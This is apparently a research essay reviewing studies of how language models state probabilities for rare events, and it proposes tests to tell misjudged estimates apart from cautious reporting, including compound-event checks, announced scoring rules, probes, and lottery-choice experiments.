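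Post-training made the problem worse in Meta's Llama 3.1, the only model family where the researchers could isolate its effect. They compared versions from before and after post-training on simulated series that grew and then crashed. At the longest range, post-training multiplied the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. This seems to count against Alur and colleagues' suspicion that post-training makes models more cautious about everything, since general caution would be expected to restrain these forecasts.

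The results are limited evidence about the tails. The pinball loss grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a few enormous misses can dominate the average, and the average doesn't show how often outcomes exceeded the forecast 90th percentile. The models also gave no percentile below the 10th or above the 90th, so the study doesn't measure how they handle a 1% chance.

### Tournaments and newer models

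Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. That is too few to tell whether events given a 5% chance really happen 5% of the time or only 2%, which would take about 330 forecasts of 5%.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bot makers also average several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and set a minimum and maximum probability. A bot's calibration near 0% and 100% therefore depends on these adjustments as well as its model.

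By July 2026, the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters in overall accuracy on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But overall accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of 3% or 97% are.

The table compares the five studies that bear on the direction of the error.

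| Study | Models | Task | Direction of error | Were the tails measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | o3, average of ten runs | 498 ForecastBench questions, with news search | Too moderate, at least in the middle | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, single runs | 1,587 ForecastBench questions, with news search | Unclear, but √3 was too strong a correction | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 23 models, including o3 and GPT-5 | 1,367 Kalshi events, with news and prices | Small errors for the best models; evidence of caution is weak | Only in bins ten points wide |
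| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 300 Kalshi questions, from memory | Too extreme | Yes, with 56 usable forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Merrill and colleagues | 29 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Ranges for quantities that grow and may crash | Top of the range too high, more so in capable models | Only from the 10th to the 90th percentile |

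## Telling a wrong estimate from a cautious report

Suppose a model writes 5% for events that happen 1% of the time. It may have misjudged their chances (a *perception-driven distortion*), or it may have judged them correctly and then written a more cautious number (a *preference-driven distortion*). A reader who sees only the 5% can't tell which it is, but the difference matters if the model also makes decisions. For example, a model that approves loans could estimate each borrower's risk correctly and lend well, even while quoting inflated risks to its users. If it misjudged the risks, it would get both the lending decisions and the quoted risks wrong.

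### A habit that training rewarded

A model stakes no money, so its "preference" here is a way of reporting that training rewarded, rather than a taste for gambling. If human raters penalized bold forecasts that failed more than they rewarded those that succeeded, a model would learn to avoid reporting numbers near 0% and 100%, even when its estimate was that extreme.

The choice of reward can shape a model's forecasts even when every reward favors honest forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120b, on the same data with five different strictly proper scoring rules. The copy trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error, while the copy trained on the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Rescaling a set of forecasts can't improve that separation, so the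 choice of reward probably affected the estimates as well as the reports.

A simple formula shows what a purely cautious report would look like. Let p be the model's internal estimate and r the number it writes, and suppose it writes the r that minimizes

(r − p)² + λ(r − ½)²

The first term is the expected Brier penalty, leaving out a part that doesn't depend on r. The second is an extra charge for moving away from 50%, and λ sets its size. The minimum is at

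r = (p + λ/2) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the model reports an estimate of 1% as 5.5%, an impossible event as 4.5%, and a certain one as 95.5%. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured λ for a real model.

A different distortion, dividing log odds by √3, has no such floor. Alur and colleagues did the reverse to correct their forecasting system, multiplying log odds by √3.

| Internal estimate | Report with λ = 0.1 | Report with log odds divided by √3 |
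|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 22% |
| 30% | 32% | 38% |

The two columns are close at 1% but far apart at 0.01%, so researchers can look for a floor by asking about less and less likely events, down to almost impossible ones. If the reported probabilities stop falling, that is one sign of cautious reporting.

One commercial model, TypeSafe's Jev, does have a floor. It answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a finding that Jev gives whole percentages and never gave 0% in 2.4 million answers. But the developers could have programmed in this 1% floor.

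### An honest guesser with the same floor

A floor can also come from the estimate itself. In the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment, a person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation. If every probability seemed equally plausible beforehand, a count of x gives an estimate of (x + 1)/(N + 2). With 20 imagined cases, the estimate can't be lower than 1/22, or 4.5%. For an event with an underlying chance of 1%, the average estimate is 5.5%. The cautious reporter with λ = 0.1 gives exactly the same numbers, but here the person reports their estimate without adjusting it.

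Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used this theory to explain errors in four models of the time: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One such sum is

P(rain) + P(cold but no rain) − P(rain or cold)

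If a model pulls every probability toward 50%, the effects don't fully cancel in the sum, because it adds two terms and subtracts only one. With λ = 0.1, the sum is 4.5 percentage points instead of zero. For a sum with two more added terms than subtracted ones, it is 9.1 points. The models' answers followed this pattern, as people's answers do, and within each family the larger model's sums were closer to zero.

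Zhu and Griffiths suggest that being trained to predict text leads the models to combine evidence with a prior, much as the Bayesian Sampler does. In a footnote, they assume that the models report their estimates truthfully. Without that assumption, cautious reporting explains the same averages equally well. Their experiment is good evidence that those early models gave answers that were inconsistent with one another, but it can't show whether the estimates or the reports caused the inconsistency.

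### The racetrack test for a language model

Snowberg and Wolfers compared bets on single horses with bets on finishing orders, and a similar comparison works for a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a company has a true chance of 10% of missing a debt payment (A) and, if it misses the payment, a 10% chance of going bankrupt within a year (B), so the chance of both is 1%. Suppose also that the distortion divides log odds by √3, which turns 10% into 22%.

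If the model misjudges each step and then multiplies, it gives 22% × 22% = 4.8% for the chance that both events happen. If it correctly estimates 1% and distorts the number only when writing it, it gives 6.6%. In both cases it gives 22% for A and 22% for B given A, so only its answer about both events together distinguishes the two explanations.

The test also works for likely events. If each of two steps has a 90% chance, the chance of both is 81%. A model that misjudges the steps gives 61% for both, and one that distorts only its reports gives 70%. The cautious reporter with λ = 0.1 would be easier to detect. It would report 13.6% for each of the two unlikely steps and 5.5% for both together, but multiplying its figures for the two steps gives only 1.9%.

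Researchers would have to ask the three questions in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answers may adjust the new one to match them. They would also have to exclude answers in which the model writes out the multiplication, since 0.22 × 0.22 gives 4.8% whatever caused the 22%. For models that reason before answering, they would have to turn the reasoning off or check it for multiplication.

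The test compares a model's answers with each other, so it doesn't require knowing what happened. This is a big advantage for rare events, because checking a stated probability of 3% against outcomes may take thousands of questions.

An answer near 4.8% would be evidence of errors at each step. But an answer near 6.6% wouldn't confirm cautious reporting, because a model that treats "A and then B" as a single event and misjudges its chance directly would also give 6.6%.

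### Wholes and parts in current models

The closest experiment so far is in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each question came with a set of records, such as reports from several news sources and how often each source had been right. In separate calls, Potash asked for the chance of a claim, the chance of a hidden fact that bears on it, and the chance of the claim if the fact were true and if it were false. The chance of the fact and the two conditional chances together imply a chance for the claim, which should match the direct answer.

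The table gives the average gap, in log odds, between the direct answer and the one implied by the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A positive lean means the direct answer tends to be higher.

| Model | Average gap, all questions | Average gap, claims with several parts, evidence described in words | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
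| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | +0.14 |

In one of the questions, the hidden fact has a 48.7% chance, and the claim has a 93.9% chance if the fact is true. The claim can't be true without the fact, so its chance is 45.8%. A model that divided log odds by √3 only when writing its answers would give 49% and 83% for the parts and 48% for the claim. The parts multiply to 41%, so the model's answer for the claim is too high by comparison, a lean of about +0.27 in log odds.

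GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 show almost no lean, so they show no sign of compressing their reports this strongly. Gemini's direct answers tend to be lower than its parts imply, the opposite of what cautious reporting would produce. In most of the models, the gaps also vary from question to question, while a fixed reporting habit should give a steadier pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the hidden facts concern how reliable a source is, and compression doesn't always push the gap in one direction for those questions.

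A small gap doesn't prove that the estimates are right, since a model that misjudges every step and multiplies its estimates would have no gap either. Potash's test is also weaker than the racetrack test in two ways. The models wrote an average of between 400 and 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer, so they could have multiplied the chances of the parts. Potash also kept the true chances of the claims and the hidden facts between 10% and 90%, so the results provide little evidence about very likely or very unlikely events.

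In the noisier models, rewording a question changed the gap by about 0.5. If answers about rare events are no noisier than that, a test at the ends of the scale would need only about 20 compound events to detect the difference between 4.8% and 6.6%, which is 0.33 in log odds.

Checking whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100% can miss compression. If the model pulls 10% up to 13.6% and 90% down to 86.4%, the total is still 100%. Questions with three possible answers work better because the probabilities average 33%, so a pull toward 50% raises the total above 100%. Li, He and Li gave Jev 160 such questions, and its three probabilities added up to 114% on average.

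Jev's answers to the opposite questions help explain that total. Its average for "the label is X" was 38.0%, when it should have been 33.3%. Its average for "the label is not X" works out to 67.4%, when it should have been 66.7%. A lean toward "yes" raises both averages, while a pull toward 50% raises the first and lowers the second. If the two effects simply add, the lean is about 2.7 points and the pull is about 2.0 points. The check doesn't show whether the pull is in Jev's estimates or in its reports.

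### Changing the announced score

A model that reports its honest estimate should give the same number under any proper scoring rule, but one that trades accuracy against caution should give different numbers, because the log score penalizes a cautious report of a rare event much more than the Brier score does. If the log score replaces the Brier term in the formula above, and λ is doubled to keep the caution near 50% the same, the best report for an estimate of 1% falls from 5.5% to 1.2%.

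Researchers could therefore ask for the same probability in separate conversations, telling the model in one that its answer will be graded by the Brier score and in another by the log score. If the number falls toward the true rate under the log score, cautious reporting is a likely cause. The test should include events with known chances, because the announcement might also make the model think harder and improve its estimate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses part of this design, asking for medical probabilities with and without a notice that answers will be scored by squared error.

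If the number doesn't change, the model's estimate may really be 5.5%, or the model may be answering from a fixed habit and ignoring what the prompt says about scoring. Several experiments suggest that models often ignore what they are told about scoring.

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating in the prompt how sure a model should be before it answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a form of this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and abstaining earned t points, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above t. At t = 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one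 percentage point.

Moon then told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked them whether to give the answer, so they had nothing to estimate. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly. The announced-score test would reveal almost nothing about such models' estimates, because they don't apply the rule even when they have the probability. Two models with 14 billion parameters did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. Moon also reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' own trial abstained more as t rose, so the test may be more useful for the strongest models.

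*REHEARSE* (2025) offers indirect evidence that models don't respond much to scoring incentives. Models first played a game that scored their stated confidence by either the log rule or a linear rule. The paper describes both rules as strictly proper, but the linear one isn't. Its expected score rises with stated confidence whenever the player is more likely to be right than wrong, so a player who is right 70% of the time does best by always claiming 100%. Yet the choice of rule changed the average calibration error by only 0.011, so the models evidently didn't push their confidence to the extremes that the linear rule rewards.

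*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies the penalty for wrong answers and criticizes leading models because neither their stated confidence nor their decisions responded. The criticism is fair for the decisions, since a model should abstain more often when the penalty is larger. But stated confidence shouldn't depend on the penalty, because the chance that an answer is right is the same whether an error loses one point or a hundred.

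A little evidence suggests that what a prompt praises affects how cautiously a model reports. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B answered math questions under prompts that praised either caution or competence. It hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 answers when the prompt praised caution and in 1 of 24 when the prompt praised competence. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it concerns hedging in general, not stated probabilities.

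Moon's rule could also test a model's estimate of a rare event more directly. Suppose a model writes 5% for an event, and the researcher then sets t at 0.97 and lets it answer "no" or abstain. The model should abstain if its estimate is really 5%, because "no" would have a 95% chance of being right, but it should answer if its estimate is 1%. The researcher would first have to check that the model follows the rule when the prompt supplies the probability.

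### Events with known chances

Asking about events with known chances removes most of the need for judgment. If the prompt describes an urn with 1 red ball and 99 blue ones, the chance of drawing red is 1%. A model that writes 5.5% has almost certainly not misjudged the urn, so the likely cause is a reporting habit. If a model writes 1% for the urn but 5% for real events with a 1% chance, either its estimates of real events are wrong or it reports cautiously only when it is uncertain. OpenAI's o3 model cut a swimming forecast from 98% to 97%, and its stated reason, hedging against unknowns, fits the second explanation.

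To narrow this down, researchers could ask questions whose answers are gradually less certain. After the urn, they could ask about the sum of several dice, which takes a calculation, and then about a loan drawn from a group in which 2 of the last 200 borrowers defaulted, which takes some judgment. An error that first appears with the dice is probably a mistake in calculation, while one that first appears with the loan could come from judgment or caution.

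Current models seem to pass the easiest version of the test, in which the prompt states every probability. All seven models Potash tested gave essentially exact answers to synthetic questions of this kind. This is evidence against a habit of reporting every probability cautiously, at least between 10% and 90%. Nobody seems to have run the full series of questions on current models for chances of 1% or less.

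Wrong answers about known probabilities can also come from poor arithmetic. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, for "intuitive" probabilities of dice events, without letting it work them out. On 480 test events and their opposites, its typical error was about 30 percentage points. Its answers became much more accurate when it could reason and saw each event together with its opposite, so most of the original error probably came from not calculating properly.

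### Why token probabilities can't settle it

A model's next-token probabilities are unreliable even in very simple settings, so they can't be assumed to be the honest estimate behind its written number. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models a sentence in which someone blindly draws a marble of a certain color from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The chance of red is 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. Across many such questions about marbles, every chat model did worse than a rule that always puts 70% on the more common color. The models' choices also depended on which color the sentence mentioned first. In the open models, post-training made the probabilities much more extreme.

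Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the same group, finds similar failures in GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 always chose the more common color, however small the difference. The group had to turn reasoning off in the two GPT-5 models to get their token probabilities, so the results don't show how those models behave in normal use.

The models could fail this way even if they would correctly write "50.3%" when asked for the chance of red. They had to complete the sentence with a color, and a model that always names the likelier color will put nearly all its probability on "red". Neither study had the models write a probability.

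Token probabilities and written ones can even err in opposite directions. Li, He and Li asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether a statement was true and, separately, whether its opposite was true. They took its answers both from the first token's probabilities and from probabilities that it wrote out. The probabilities for a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged about 74% in the first-token version and 105% in the written version. Both versions can't faithfully reflect a single estimate, so at least one adds an error of its own.

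### Reading the estimate from activations

Probes are meant to avoid relying on the report. In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues at the companies Goodfire and Eternis compared probes with three models' written confidence on forecasting questions. The table gives the average calibration error for each model.

| Model | Error of written confidence | Error of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
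| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

If the probes show the models' actual estimates, the Eternis model's reports were too bold, not too cautious. Its written confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. The prompt already stated that a Brier-type score would penalize confident errors, so announcing such a rule isn't enough to produce calibrated numbers. The results reveal little about the ends of the scale, because the main comparison used ten bins of equal width. They also measure the models' confidence in their own answers, not their estimates of rare events.

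A more basic problem is that the probes were trained on outcomes. A bank could train a program to predict defaults from its loan officers' notes, and the program could do better than the officers. That would show the notes contain useful evidence, but not that the officers had weighed it correctly and then written down the wrong risk. Similarly, a probe may produce a better estimate from information that the model holds but never combined.

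One comparison in the same study suggests that learning from outcomes explains part of the gain. The researchers gave competition mathematics problems to a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. This time they also used outcomes to rescale the written confidence. The rescaled numbers had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it captured information that the written numbers lacked.

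The dice experiment shows that a probe can be badly misleading. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma's activations to predict the true chances of 3,456 dice events. The probe fitted those events almost perfectly, but its predictions for new events had a slightly negative correlation with the true chances. Gemma's activations have 3,584 numbers for each token, more than the number of training events, so a linear probe could fit the training data almost regardless of what the activations meant.

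They also tried a method that does not use the true chances. It looks for a feature in the activations that changes sign when the question changes from an event to its opposite, and converts that feature into a probability. On new events, the sum of the recovered probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by 4 points on average, compared with 14 points for the probabilities Gemma wrote. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written ones, and rescaling each written pair to add up to 100% made the written ones at least as consistent. These results give little evidence that Gemma had a better estimate than the one it reported.

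A more convincing probe study would rescale the written numbers with the same outcome data, as the mathematics test did, and check whether the probe still does better. It would also train the probe on one kind of event and test it on another, since a real estimate should carry over. Finally, it would change the activations the probe reads and check whether the model's decisions change to match. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did this for confidence in trivia answers, but not for the chances of rare events.

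The table compares what the two explanations predict for an event with a true chance of 1%, to which a model gives about 5%.

| Test | If the estimate is wrong | If the report is cautious | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about less and less likely events | The numbers usually keep falling, though an estimate based on a few imagined cases has a floor | The numbers may stop at a floor | Jev never gives 0%, for unknown reasons; nobody has run this on current chatbots |
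| Ask about two 10% steps and about both together (log odds divided by √3) | 4.8% if the model misjudges each step; 6.6% if it misjudges the combined event | 6.6% | Nobody has run this for rare events; Potash found small gaps in the best models between 10% and 90% |
| Announce the log score instead of the Brier score | The number stays the same | The number falls toward 1%, unless the habit is fixed | Nobody has run this for rare events; related tests mostly find weak responses |
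| Let the model answer "no" or abstain at t = 0.97 | It abstains | It answers "no" | Nobody has run this for rare events; Moon's small models hardly respond to t |
| State the chance in the prompt | The number is right | The number is too high, unless the model is cautious only when uncertain | Nearly exact between 10% and 90% in Potash's synthetic questions; nobody has run the full series at 1% or below |
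| Read the estimate with a probe | The probe gives about 5% | The probe gives about 1% | Probes were better calibrated in three models, but they learned from outcomes; nobody has run this for rare events |

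## Tracing a distortion to human text

A model that writes 5% for events that happen 2% of the time makes the same error as bettors who overpay for long shots, but it may not have learned the error from them. Training can produce this error in at least three ways, and each would lead to different results for a *base model* (one that has only been through pretraining), for the assistant developers make from it, and for different subjects.

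### Three routes to the same error

In the simplest case, a model learns to copy the probabilities that people write, including their errors, even if its training text contains enough information about the outcomes to produce better estimates.

A model can also learn how often events happen from descriptions of them. After reading about thousands of bills, it could estimate how often a bill becomes law, even if it had never seen anyone put a probability on it. This could make a model more accurate than the forecasters it has read, but only if the descriptions are representative. News coverage isn't representative, as Lichtenstein and colleagues' newspaper counts of homicide and heart disease showed.

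The third route is post-training. Alur and colleagues suspect that human ratings teach models to hedge, while rewards for right answers may teach them to be too sure. Although the raters are human, the distortion comes from what they reward rather than from errors in human text.

| Route | Base model | After post-training | Across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying numbers | Already distorted | Still distorted, unless post-training corrects it | Follows the errors in the numbers people publish on each subject |
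| Learning from described outcomes | Already distorted where coverage is selective | Still distorted, unless post-training corrects it | Follows the coverage: too high for events that reporters favor |
| Post-training | Little or no distortion | Distorted | Much the same everywhere, or strongest on the subjects used in training |

Base models are awkward to test because they imitate whoever seems to have written the prompt. The same model could have a slope above 1 when the prompt looks like a betting page and below 1 when it looks like an intelligence report.

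Most of the evidence so far comes from simpler tasks than forecasting.

### What models mean by "unlikely"

Psychologists have long surveyed what numbers people attach to words for probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a benchmark that combines 20 such surveys. They gave each model eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100.

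The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other words higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero, and others a chance near 50%.

Petridis and colleagues also added up the numbers for each pair of opposite words, which should total 100 if the words are exact opposites. The last column is half the difference between the two sums.

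| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average rise per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

These models rated both "unlikely" and "likely" higher than people do. Compression toward 50 would not explain this, because it would raise "unlikely" but lower "likely." The shift may be about two points larger for negative words, but the evidence for that is weak.

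A model that repeated the survey averages for "likely" and "unlikely" would give numbers that sum to 85, not 95.7, so the models probably didn't simply copy those averages. But they may have copied other text. Doctors and intelligence agencies use standard scales that assign numbers to such words, often placing "likely" and "unlikely" equally far from 50%. The surveys are also old, so people may use the words differently now.

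Petridis and colleagues attribute the shared order to pretraining text. That is plausible because nearly every model shows this order, regardless of size or developer, but they didn't compare any model before and after post-training.

An earlier study found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with 123 people on 17 expressions of probability. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median matched people's on "almost certain" and "about even", but differed by 15 points on "likely" and 10 on "unlikely".

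Tang and colleagues also questioned GPT-4 in Chinese. Its median for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40, perhaps because a common Chinese word for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". This suggests that the numbers depend partly on how people use words in each language. But the human survey was in English, so the study can't show whether the Chinese answers match what Chinese speakers mean.

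Converting between words and numbers also loses precision. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and later asked what number the word stands for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 points for Llama 3 8B, which is worse than always answering 50. If a model has mostly read that an event is "unlikely" and has to turn that into a number, even a 4.5-point error is large compared with a true chance of 2%.

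### Round numbers

Like human forecasters, models also prefer round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

Between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five, although only 21 of the 101 available numbers are. For two open models, Dai and Wang also looked at the next-token probabilities just before each model wrote its rating. Among the five most likely tokens, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B.

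This kind of rounding can look like the favorite-longshot bias. Suppose a model has sound estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% for four equally large groups of events, but writes only multiples of 5%. If it avoids 0%, it writes 5% for all four groups, and about 2.1% of the events happen. With *a* at zero, the recalibration slope is 1.3, so the forecasts look compressed even though the underlying estimates are sound. If the model instead rounds to the nearest multiple, it writes 0% for the first three groups, and about 1.2% of those events happen. Rounding can therefore make forecasts too moderate or too extreme, depending on whether the model writes 0%. The same is true at the top of the scale, with 95% and 100%.

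Dai and Wang suggest that the tendency to give round numbers comes from how often those numbers appear in pretraining text. In one test that supports this, they asked GPT-5.2 for a rating from 0 to 73, and 77% of its answers were still multiples of five, even though 50 and 70 aren't natural stopping points on that scale. The tendency seems to depend on the numbers themselves rather than their positions on the scale.

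Their other evidence is weaker. Across scales, the share of token probability on round numbers correlates with the share of round answers, at 0.93 and 0.91. But a model's answers come from its token probabilities, so the two should move together whatever caused the preference for round numbers. For models with public training data, a direct test would be to count how often each number appears in the training text and check whether the model prefers the common ones.

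A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. The share of token probability on multiples of five fell to 67% in Llama 4 Maverick and 70% in Qwen3-235B. In all seven models that Dai and Wang tested on this scale, confidence also became a better indicator of which answers were right. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 8 points to 5.

For rare events, though, this scale would make things worse. It moves in steps of five percentage points, so a model can't express anything between 0% and 5%. The improvement was in models' confidence in their own answers, which was mostly high, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of 1% or 2%.

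### Choices between lotteries

Economists measure how people treat small chances by offering them lotteries, and several groups have now done the same with models. A typical choice might be between a 1% chance of $1,000 and a sure $30. The prompt states the chance, so the model has nothing to estimate, and its choice depends on how much weight it gives the 1%. Many of these studies use a weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

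w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

As with β in Prelec's curve, a γ of 1 means no distortion, a lower value gives small chances too much weight, and a higher value gives them too little. The standard estimates for people are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, according to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025).

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted γ to the choices of seven models on 35 pairs of lotteries, asking about each pair 256 times. They told the two models that could reason, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values. The human figure comes from an earlier experiment in Vietnam. The third column shows the formula's result for a 1% chance.

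| Who chose | γ | Weight on a 1% chance | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.685 | 4.1% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 6.3% | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 | 3.0% | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 2.3% | 0.134 | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.867 | 1.8% | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.896 | 1.6% | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 0.0002% | 0.115 | 0.206 |
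| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | 0.000005% | 0.047 | 0.116 |

The error is the average gap between how often the formula predicts the safer choice and how often the model makes it. R² measures how much better the formula does than a coin flip. Wang and colleagues accept a fit if the error is at most 0.20 and R² is at least 0.10. These limits exclude Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

Passing that test doesn't make γ meaningful. Qwen2.5 7B passes with the lowest error, yet its γ implies that it treats a 1% chance like a chance of 1 in 19 million. The model probably chose by some other rule, and the formula was flexible enough to fit those choices. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with words that each model had matched to similar chances, γ changed substantially in most models, though it should have stayed about the same if it measured a stable distortion of probability.

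*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), the largest comparison, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved almost like an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The leading ones had correlations with that agent between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their choice when the researchers reordered the options.

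Neither group closely matched the human participants. The highest correlation between a leading model and the participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants' correlation with the payoff-maximizing agent was only 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues chose lotteries similar to those on which people are known to depart from payoff maximization.

They also fitted a weighting parameter separately for lotteries with stated chances and for lotteries described only by a list of past payouts. As before, 1 means no distortion. The fit is the correlation between predicted and actual choices.

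| Who chose | Parameter, stated chances | Fit | Parameter, past payouts | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
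| People | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

With stated chances, GPT-5.1's parameter is almost the same as people's, although it chose very differently from them. The match in the first column doesn't show that GPT-5.1 inherited the human weighting of probabilities, because the study used only three basic pairs of lotteries, and many values of the parameter can predict the same choices. For example, anyone who values money in proportion to its amount will take a 1% chance of $1,000 over a sure $5, whether they weight the chance at 1% or at 2.4%. The estimate is loose even when the formula predicts choices almost perfectly, as it does for two open reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, with parameters of 0.82 and 1.16.

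The human estimate is no more reliable, because it depends on the formula used. When Ge and colleagues used a more standard version of prospect theory, which fitted the data about equally well, the parameter for people fell from 0.79 to 0.13. They therefore advise caution about the fitted values, but their finding that there are two groups of AI models doesn't depend on the formula.

### Why a weighted choice needn't mean a distorted forecast

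Suppose a model chooses a 1% chance of $1,000 over a sure $30. If it values money in proportion to its amount, it is giving the 1% a weight of at least 3%. It could still answer "1%" when asked for the chance of winning, since the number is in the prompt. The weight describes how the model uses a probability it has been given, while a forecast requires it to estimate one. Racetrack prices, similarly, may reflect how bettors weight a horse's chances as well as how they estimate them.

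A model that always maximizes expected payoff in lotteries may still forecast a 5% chance for an event whose true chance is 2%. Lotteries with stated chances would not expose this error, because the model doesn't have to estimate the chances.

A model's choices are also easy to change without giving it new information about the odds. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* asked GPT-4o what sure amount it would accept in place of each gamble, and its answers were close to the gambles' average payoffs. When the researchers assigned it a personality but kept the stated chances the same, it became cautious or risk-seeking, especially when they varied its openness to experience.

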